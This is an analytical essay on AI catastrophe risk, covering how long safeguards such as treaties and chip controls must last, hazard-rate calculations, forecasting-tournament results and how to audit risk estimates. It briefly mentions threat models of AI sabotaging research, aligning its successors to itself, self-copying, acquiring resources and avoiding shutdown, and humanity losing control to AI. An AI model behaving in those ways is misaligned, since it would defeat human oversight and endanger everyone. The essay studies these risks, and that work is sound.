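Expiry dates limit emergency powers only if somebody can enforce them. Roman dictators traditionally served at most six months, and that limit held for centuries until Sulla and Caesar had armies that nobody could resist. Nobody could enforce an expiry date on an actor that had disarmed the whole world, either. Expiry is more credible for a treaty between powers that can still leave it, but with a fixed date, every company also knows when to have its chips ready for a race. Requiring the parties to renew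 the treaty every few years, with a gradual restart if they don't, would reduce that danger.

Transparent verification makes war by mistake less likely and shows citizens what their inspectors are doing. But the information that proves compliance can also threaten security, which Gan notes as one explanation for why arms control is rare. An inspector who knows where every data center is and how well it is protected has a list of targets. Inspections that confirm only a few agreed facts, such as the number of chips and the size of training runs, reveal less but make cheating easier.

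Safeguards can make a fairly safe defeater worse overall. Suppose they cut the danger the defeater itself creates in the opening example from 5% to 2%, but slow enforcement enough to add a 4% risk of catastrophe. Suppose they also make the defeater harder to establish, so that its chance of holding falls from 30% to 25%. The total risk then rises from 29.5% to 31.5%. If the defeater's own danger had been 20% and the safeguards cut it to 5% with the same drawbacks, the total would fall from 34% to about 32%. Divided authority is therefore worth much more for a single actor who would control the world than for a chip registry.

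Governments may also be more willing to accept a defeater that is hard to abuse. If the safeguards in the first case raised the defeater's chance of holding to 35% instead of lowering it to 25%, the total risk would be about 28%, slightly lower than without the safeguards.

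## How long a defeater must last

To prevent the catastrophe rather than just delay it, a defeater must last until AI is no longer dangerous. The 5% estimate for an effective capability ceiling, for example, is the chance that governments will agree on one, and does not include the chance that it will still hold in 2060.

### Low hazards and falling hazards

A defeater's hazard rate is the chance that it fails in a given year if it has held until then. If the rate is a constant h, the chance of lasting t years is (1 − h)ᵗ. At 1% a year, a defeater has a 37% chance of lasting a century.

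Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes a constant hazard as the simplest model of survival. Under this model, a defeater with a 1% chance of failing each year has a half-life of 69 years, but anyone who wants to be 80% sure that it will hold can rely on it for only about 22 years, or about ten to be 90% sure.

If the hazard is constant, a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years requires a hazard of about 0.01% a year. The alternative is a hazard that keeps falling. In the last row of this table, the hazard is 1% a year for the first decade and halves in each later decade.

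| Hazard per year | Lasts 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% | 90% | 37% | Under 0.01% | Almost 0% |
| Constant 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| Constant 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1%, halved every decade | 90% | 82% | 82% | 82% |

A defeater eventually fails under any constant hazard, however low, but it has an 82% chance of lasting indefinitely under the falling hazard, because the yearly risks add up to only about 20%. A constant hazard of 0.1% starts out ten times lower than the falling one, but after about two centuries it produces a higher cumulative chance of failure.

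The hazard must also fall fast enough. If it were 1% a year in the first decade, a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on, the defeater would have a 59% chance of lasting 1,000 years, and its chance of surviving would keep shrinking toward zero over longer periods.

It is very hard to learn from experience that a hazard is low. A treaty with a 2% annual hazard has a 55% chance of surviving thirty years, and one with a 0.2% annual hazard has a 94% chance. Thirty years of survival therefore favor the lower figure by less than two to one.

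A defeater can also seem to get sturdier when it doesn't. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) discusses this effect, which demographers have long known, in data on AI systems. Suppose a new treaty is equally likely to be fragile, with a 5% annual hazard, or sturdy, with a 0.1% annual hazard. If it survives fifty years, it is about 93% likely to be the sturdy kind. Its survival is evidence that it was sturdy from the start, even though it has grown no stronger. Uncertainty about the hazard also makes long survival more likely than the average hazard implies. A new treaty of this sort has a 46% chance of lasting a century, compared with 8% under a constant hazard at the average of the two rates.

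### Risks over thousands of years

Cappelen and colleagues ask whether humanity will survive AI for a few thousand years. They give three reasons to doubt that people could oversee dangerous AI for that long, and these reasons apply to most defeaters that people have to maintain.

Cappelen and colleagues point out that safety measures depend on fallible parts, such as a human operator or an off switch, so each leaves a small risk, and small risks accumulate. If a defeater has a 1% chance of failing each century, independently, it has a 26% chance of failing within 3,000 years. They say that the risks accumulate only if they are not perfectly correlated. Suppose scientists are 99% sure that a physical law makes some dangerous system impossible. If they are right, they are right in every century, so the risk stays at 1%. The risk of a treaty failing does accumulate, because each new government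 can decide to break it.

Their next argument is that safety and danger will grow at uneven rates. Even if safety is usually ahead, a new capability will occasionally appear that existing safeguards can't handle. If this happens in one year out of twenty, and each such year carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, then 3,000 years would include 150 dangerous years, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 95%. But this assumes that dangerous years keep coming at the same rate. If the first came after 20 years, and the gap then doubled each time, there would be only seven in 3,000 years, with a total risk of about 13%. New capabilities might become rarer like this if AI approached the limits of what physics allows.

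Finally, people are tempted to take more risk when things have gone well. While AI systems stay safe, researchers will keep making them more powerful, and may accept slightly less control in return for much more power. A ban on AI would face a similar problem, since after thirty years people would notice the benefits they had gone without but would never have seen the disaster the ban prevented. Likewise, after vaccination made measles rare, some parents came to fear the vaccine more than a disease they had never seen.

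Commercial aviation shows that an activity can become safer as it grows. Its deadliest year was 1972, and airlines now carry roughly ten times as many passengers. But engineers made flying safer largely by studying crashes, and if a common defeater failed, there might be nobody left to study what went wrong.

Cappelen and colleagues add that none of their examples of people learning from accidents has influenced technology for a thousand years. This is weak evidence because all the examples are from the last century. Their other arguments are better, but these depend on the risks being at least partly independent and never falling close to zero. These arguments are also much less worrying over a few decades. In the example with one dangerous year in twenty, the risk over fifty years is only about 5%.

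### The time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan called the period in which a civilization can destroy itself but has not learned to avoid doing so the "time of perils". Ord argues in *The Precipice* that humanity is in such a period now. In *#72*, a podcast interview by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), he puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at about one in six. He says the period can last only a few centuries, because people will either lower the risk or succumb to it. At one in six per century, humanity would have a 40% chance of surviving five centuries and a 16% chance of surviving ten.

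Ord's goal is "existential security", in which existential risk is low and stays low. *What is existential security* quotes his example of a 1% risk per century. If the risk stayed there, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If people cut it by a tenth every century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Ord thinks this may take no more effort in later centuries than in earlier ones, because good institutions and a better understanding of risk protect many centuries at once. The number of dangerous technologies to invent may also be limited.

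In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad points out that if every century is equally dangerous, removing all of this century's risk is worth at most one more century of human life, because the next century's risk remains. The benefit becomes enormous only if the time of perils is short and the risk afterward is very low. He examines three common reasons for expecting this and finds them inadequate.

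One suggestion is that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad asks how, and by how much. Uniting all nations, for instance, would give governments more reason to protect everyone. But the largest countries already contain 5% to 15% or more of the world's people, so unity would make the problem at most twenty times as important to their governments.

Another argument comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which richer societies spend more on safety because they have more to lose. Thorstad objects that most of the risk comes from new technology, not from consumption as the model assumes, and that countries underpay for safety because most of the benefit goes to others. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could deflect them toward it. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a forum discussion, identifies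 the model's main assumptions as being that safety research reduces risk exponentially and that it does so quickly.

The third reason is that people will settle other planets. This would help against asteroids, but Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligent machine in control of Earth.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, replies that even a constant risk might be low enough. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought the commonly assumed 0.1% yearly chance of extinction was at least ten times too high. At 0.01% a year, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 years. But Ng was concerned with extinction, and a permanent loss of power to AI could be much more likely.

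Thorstad is right that a falling risk needs a cause. Ord argues that humanity must lower the risk or perish, which gives people a reason to lower it but is not evidence that they will. Still, most defeaters do not need to meet Thorstad's standard, because he is asking whether reducing risk has astronomical value. A treaty that cut the danger tenfold for two centuries would be well worth having even if its value were not astronomical.

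He also sets aside the possibility that AI itself ends the time of perils, for example by putting civilization under a single entity that manages the risks, so his criticism does not apply to early stabilization. Some models of AI development assume such an ending. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) counts the danger only until AI surpasses top experts in every field, on the grounds that such an AI, if still under control, could help align its successors. On that assumption, the time of perils would last months or years, not centuries. If the assumption is wrong, the model leaves out most of the risk.

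### What would end each defeater

The six candidates would end for different reasons, and some would probably end much sooner than others. The table ranks them by how long they would last once in place. The yearly chances are rough judgments, and the last column treats them as constant.

| Defeater | Most likely end | Chance of ending per year | Direction of that chance | Lasts 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
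| Early stabilization | A coup or a change of leadership | 1% | Falling | 74% |
| Capability plateau | A discovery | 2% | Falling | 55% |
| Strong global coordination | A defection or a change of leadership | 3% | Probably rising | 40% |
| AI-enabled defense | A new kind of attack | 4% | Uneven | 29% |
| Slow adoption | Cheaper and easier ways to use AI | 5% | Rising | 21% |
| Control of chips | Cheaper training or a rival supply chain | 15% | Rising | Under 1% |

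Stabilization comes first because the leader would have disarmed anyone who could end it. Every year that people try and fail to get past a plateau is evidence that the barrier is real. But if somebody does get past it, nobody can undo the discovery, whereas governments can repair a broken treaty.

Arms treaties between rivals have sometimes lasted decades. The Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships from 1922 to 1936, the American and Soviet treaty on missile defense lasted from 1972 to 2002, and their treaty on intermediate-range missiles lasted from 1987 to 2019. Each ended after a member decided to leave. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970. An AI treaty might be harder to keep as rivals become closer in computing power. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would need 4.4 months instead of 12 to catch up in secret, and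 deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

Slow adoption will probably end gradually, since each company that adopts AI makes it easier for the next. The 5% figure matches the earlier estimate of a 60% chance that AI will take more than ten years to do most of the work in rich economies. Chip control comes last because a limit on training becomes less effective as algorithms improve, unless governments keep lowering it.

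### What people must achieve in the meantime

Delay has some value even if nobody uses the extra time, because people get to live those years. It also does harm if safe AI would have cured diseases sooner. But a temporary defeater is most valuable when it gives people time to remove the danger.

The outcome therefore depends on whether the preparations are finished before the defeater fails. Suppose a treaty has a 3% chance of failing each year, and the preparations have a 5% chance of being finished each year. The preparations then finish first about 62% of the time. Doubling their pace would raise this to 77%, and so would halving the treaty's annual chance of failure. Working faster is therefore as useful as making the treaty more durable, and may be easier.

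Each route to catastrophe has to be prevented in a different way, and a common defeater has to last until the slowest of these preparations is finished. Researchers would need to know how to build systems more capable than the existing ones and how to check that they are safe. Builders would have to install air filters and DNA companies would have to screen their orders to guard against misuse. Governments would need inspections good enough that neither side feared a secret project. People would need incomes and political influence that did not depend on their work. If these tasks took 10, 15, 20 and 30 years, a defeater that ended after 15 years would leave enough time to deal with misalignment and misuse, but conflict and gradual disempowerment would remain possible.

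Plan A, set out in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, people would use the decade to solve alignment, spread AI's power widely and keep the process reversible. Ten years could be long enough to solve alignment but too short to build new political institutions.

Much shorter delays can help with a specific task. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research, partly to postpone when a model could sabotage that research or align its successor to itself. The delay is useful if nine months is long enough to find out whether a model can be trusted.

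Gan's scenario gives an idea of how much safety research might be necessary. Without any new safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous per month as the rules allow. Reducing the danger to the permitted level would mean halving it nearly six times, which would take at least 17 months even if a company devoted all its computing power to safety. Anthropic's six-week delay is far shorter, and Gan's figure covers only misalignment.

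Gan also distinguishes "step hazard", the danger of training a stronger model, from "state hazard", the danger of keeping current models in use. A pause removes only the step hazard. If existing models posed a 0.5% risk of catastrophe a year, the total risk over a thirty-year pause would still be 14% unless people used the time to make those models safer.

A defeater can have an end date or an end condition. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a halt that would last until researchers had justified confidence that they could resume without catastrophic risk, and Scher and colleagues propose something similar. A condition is safer than a date because preparing to resume safely might take longer than expected. But companies that want to resume will argue that they have met the condition, and if nobody ever meets it, the halt has to be permanent.

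### How the horizon changes the cap

A cap on the probability of catastrophe applies to a particular period. Suppose a common defeater without a leak has a 60% chance of being in place at the end of 2026. The cap for any later date is 1 minus the chance that it is in place and lasts until then:

| Hazard per year | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2100 | Within 3,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% | 42% | 71% | Almost 100% |
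| 1%, halved every decade | 42% | 51% | 51% |
| Constant 0.01% | 40% | 40% | 56% |

The first two rows have the same cap for 2030, so someone who cares only about the next four years can ignore whether the hazard will fall. Over the next 3,000 years, the cap is about one half if the hazard falls, and there is no cap if it doesn't. The long-run caps can be much too high because they ignore the chance that people remove the danger before the defeater fails.

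In the podcast interview, Ord estimates a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future if they do. Multiplying these gives a 10% risk. The 50% chance that nobody builds such AI this century caps the risk from it at 50% for this century, but not for the next, because somebody might build it in 2101.

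People who compare estimates of AI risk often overlook that the estimates cover different periods. The 75% risk in Gan's scenario covers 18 months, Ord's 10% covers a century, and the estimates in Cappelen and colleagues' table cover a few thousand years. Someone who accepts Ord's 10% can't also accept the table's 6.25% for a moderate optimist, because the table's longer period includes this century. A risk that stayed at 10% per century would total about 96% over 3,000 years, while one that started at 10% and halved every century would total about 19%.

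## Low risk estimates that depend on one defeater

Two people can have very different reasons for giving the same low estimate of AI risk over the same period. One may be nearly certain of a single defeater, so a modest doubt about it would multiply their estimate. The other may have several reasons, and giving up any one of them would change their estimate only slightly. To distinguish these cases, we can ask each person which defeater their estimate depends on most, how sure they are of it, and what they would estimate without it.

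### Three people who all say 1%

Ana is 98% sure that a leak-free common defeater will hold, and she thinks catastrophe has a 50% chance if it doesn't. Her estimate of the risk is 2% × 50%, or 1%. If a good counterargument lowers her confidence in the defeater to 80%, her estimate rises to 20% × 50%, or 10%.

Ben relies on two independent common defeaters, one with a 90% chance of holding and the other with an 80% chance. He thinks catastrophe has a 50% chance if both fail, so his estimate is 10% × 20% × 50%, or 1%. If his confidence in the more likely defeater falls from 90% to 80%, his estimate rises only to 2%.

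The comparison is a little unfair to Ana, because she loses 18 points of confidence and Ben loses 10. But the same loss would still hurt her more. Each point of confidence she loses adds half a point to her estimate. Each point Ben loses in his stronger defeater adds only a tenth of a point, because the other defeater would probably still prevent the catastrophe. In general:

points added per point of confidence lost = risk if the defeater fails − risk if it holds

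Clara gives a common defeater only a 30% chance, but she thinks that even without it the risk would be about 1.4%. Her estimate is therefore also 1%.

| | Chance of each defeater | Risk if all of them fail | Estimate | Estimate without the most likely defeater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 98% | 50% | 1% | 50% |
| Ben | 90% and 80% | 50% | 1% | 10% |
| Clara | 30% | 1.4% | 1% | 1.4% |

Anyone who wants to change Clara's mind has to argue about what happens once dangerous AI exists, because proving to her that her defeater will fail would hardly change it.

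Ana's reasoning may also contain mistakes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that her argument for the defeater is flawed, and that if it is, the defeater has only a 50% chance of holding. Her overall confidence in the defeater then falls to about 93%, and her risk estimate rises to 3.4%. The same doubt about Ben's stronger defeater would raise his estimate to 1.4%.

The weak point in Ben's estimate is the assumption that the two defeaters are independent. If the stronger one fails only when the weaker one also fails, both fail 10% of the time and his estimate should be 5%.

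### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Some of the best-known low estimates come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the 169 participants were 80 experts on existential risks and 89 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions). They made forecasts alone and then debated them in teams, and could win prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 yet, so for distant questions the institute rewarded participants who correctly predicted each other's answers.

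*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. For a disaster in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were about 2% and 12%. The paper also reports that the two groups hardly converged after months of debate running to millions of words, and that they disagreed most about AI.

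Slow AI progress explains little of the superforecasters' low figure of 0.38%. The tournament also asked when Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the median superforecaster gave this a 21% chance by 2050 and 75% by 2100. If one person held these views and thought only AGI could cause extinction, their estimate of the risk given AGI by 2100 would be 0.38% ÷ 75%, or about 0.5%. If they also thought AGI after 2050 would come too late to cause extinction by 2100, their estimate given AGI by 2050 would still be only 0.38% ÷ 21%, or about 1.8%.

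So the typical superforecaster resembled Clara much more than Ana. But medians for different questions can come from different people, and some participants' low estimates may have depended heavily on AGI arriving late.

### Mistakes about AI progress

By mid-2025, the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters underestimated it more. They gave a 9% chance to the scores that AI reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, while experts gave 21%. For MMLU, which has exam questions from many subjects, superforecasters gave 7% and experts gave 25%.

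The superforecasters did worst on the International Mathematical Olympiad. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

The superforecasters were thus about as confident that AI would not win gold as Ana is in her defeater. One such miss is weak evidence of poor calibration, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 98% predictions fail one time in fifty. All these questions depend on how fast AI improves, so the misses are closer to one mistake than to several. But that mistake would seriously undermine a low risk estimate that depends on slow progress.

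Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the pattern has continued. He scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd has long argued that AGI may come soon, so he is not a neutral judge, but he also found that his own 2025 forecasts were too slow.

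These errors are a reason to put less trust in a defeater that requires AI to improve slowly, but they are much weaker evidence about what would happen once very capable AI existed. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute also found no clear connection between how well people forecast in the short term and their views of long-term risk, so we can't use the tournament's record to decide whose estimate of extinction to believe.

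### What skeptics and worried forecasters assumed

In April and May 2023, the institute tried to find out why such people disagree. It brought together 11 people skeptical about AI risk, mostly superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about it. In the resulting study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the median skeptic gave a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 20%.

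The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. A capability plateau below that level therefore can't explain the skeptics' low risk estimate.

But the skeptics expected the rest of the process to be much slower. Some of them argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, or that a long tail of tasks would still require people. The institute asked both groups when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

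Over a longer period, the groups nearly agreed. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the median skeptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant a 40% chance, that AI will cause extinction, a major decline in population or very low self-reported well-being within a thousand years.

Slow timelines seem to explain much of this, but not all, because the thousand-year question also covered less extreme outcomes than the question about 2100. If the skeptics had spread their 30% evenly over the thousand years, between 2% and 3% would fall before 2100, about twenty times their 0.12% estimate of existential catastrophe. They must have expected most of the danger to come later, or most bad outcomes to fall short of an existential catastrophe.

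Three other disagreements had little to do with timing. The skeptics thought that AI would less often develop goals that lead to extinction, that killing everyone would remain difficult even for advanced AI, and that society would respond better to the danger.

Two skeptics can therefore both estimate the risk at 0.12% but differ greatly in how much one change of mind would raise it. Suppose the first sees a 1% chance that AI far surpasses people in every domain before 2100, and a 12% chance of catastrophe if it does. If new evidence raises the 1% to 50%, the estimate rises from 0.12% to 6%. The second relies equally on slow timelines, harmless goals, the difficulty of killing everyone and a good response from society. If these are independent, each needs about an 81% chance of protecting humanity to give a total risk of 0.12%. If this skeptic stopped relying on slow timelines entirely, the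 estimate would rise only to 0.64%.

The second skeptic's low estimate, however, depends heavily on the four protections being independent. If all four failed together, the risk would be 19%, close to the concerned group's estimate. Some dependence seems likely, because an AI that surpassed people sooner would also leave society less time to respond.

Discussion did little to reduce the disagreement between the groups. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the study as exploring the limits of such collaborations. One of the most useful questions the participants found was whether evaluators would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 points by only one point.

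### Timelines that shortened in 2026

Evidence about timelines has since changed quickly. The AI Futures Project publishes regular forecasts of when AI will automate AI research. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved one member's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) reported only a slight further change.

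The revision in November was much larger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Previously, even the forecaster in the group who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance of its arrival before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

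Their main evidence is a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it did historically, and guessed that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on the report, concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. She writes that if each gain in speed leads to further gains, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

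Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel also brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028.

Suppose that in 2022 someone accepted the superforecasters' 1% chance of AGI by 2030 and thought that, if AGI arrived, there would be a 50% chance of catastrophe by the same date. Their estimate of the risk by 2030 was therefore 0.5%. Now suppose they give Lifland and colleagues' view a 20% chance of being right, and assume a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 if it is right and 1% if it is wrong. Their chance of AGI rises to about 11% and their risk estimate to about 5%, roughly ten times what it was, even though they still think the view is probably wrong.

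Someone with a conditional risk of 0.5% would raise their estimate only to about 0.05%, which is still negligible. Shorter timelines also matter less to people whose low estimates rely on slow adoption, because even a superhuman researcher in a laboratory would not immediately run hospitals or ministries.

### When strong confidence in one defeater is reasonable

A low risk estimate can be reasonable even if it depends on one defeater. Physicists are far more than 98% sure that nobody will build a perpetual-motion machine, mainly because it would violate the conservation of energy. People have tested that principle in many ways, and a machine that violated it would contradict much of the rest of physics. Someone with evidence this strong for a defeater should not lower their confidence just to look modest.

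Strong confidence can also be justified when a forecast covers a short period. In early 2023, someone could reasonably have been 99% sure that no AI would take over the world that year, simply because no model could reliably finish a task that took a person several hours. Extending this argument to the next thirty years would have required knowing how fast AI would improve. As AI improves, the argument justifies such confidence over shorter periods.

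Skeptics can also dispute how much the new forecasts prove. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He looks at the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, where length is the time a person would need. Extrapolations from benchmark scores give lengths 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than these extrapolations predict.

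This is good evidence that benchmarks exaggerate how much real work AI can do alone. But it doesn't directly contradict METR, because AI can speed up research without completing long tasks unaided, for example by doing many short ones. It also doesn't justify 98% confidence in slow progress. The evidence on both sides leaves wide uncertainty about the next few years, so a low risk estimate for that period needs support from something besides slow progress.

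### Auditing high estimates

A very high estimate can depend just as heavily on one assumption. This is easier to see in the chance of survival, which triples if a forecaster raises it from 5% to 15%.

Dan is 95% sure that governments and companies will handle AI badly. If they do, he expects nearly every defeater to fail and puts the chance of catastrophe at 95%. If they handle it well, he puts the chance at 20%. His overall estimate is about 91%. If his confidence falls to 70%, the estimate drops to about 73% and the chance of survival triples, from 9% to 27%. Each point of confidence he loses lowers his estimate by three quarters of a point, so his estimate is even more sensitive than Ana's. Soares's argument has this form, since he attributes the correlation among his many obstacles to humanity's competence.

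People who give high estimates can also assume, without giving a reason, that a defeater will fail. Lifland and colleagues' forecasts apply only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown, and people can easily leave out that condition when they repeat the dates. Suppose a superhuman researcher has an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent that. The overall chance is then 60%. Anyone who starts from 80% has assumed that governments and companies will not slow down.

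The November revision also depends heavily on METR's measurement of one company. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone accounts for a factor of 1.7, but the same calculation gives about 1.2 at the low end of METR's range.

Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November below 4%. A surprising measurement may reflect a real change or an error. Suppose the prior chance was 4%, and that METR had an 80% chance of reporting such a speed-up if it was real and a 5% chance if it wasn't. The speed-up is then only 40% likely to be real. If the chance of a false alarm were 1% instead, it would be 77% likely. Lifland and colleagues are partly protected from this error because they also extrapolate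 other trends, including Anthropic's own figures on automation. Most of those methods give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

Some of their earlier forecasts erred in the other direction. *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario, described AI going from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI has moved both ways. It was 2027 between late 2022 and January 2025, and he moved it to 2028 a month later, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

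Such errors matter more for high estimates that cover a short period. At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's leap to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Someone who expects catastrophe by the end of 2028 would have to lower their estimate a lot to allow for that delay, but a 90% estimate for the whole century would barely need to change, unless the person holding it thought people would use the extra year or two to put a defeater in place.
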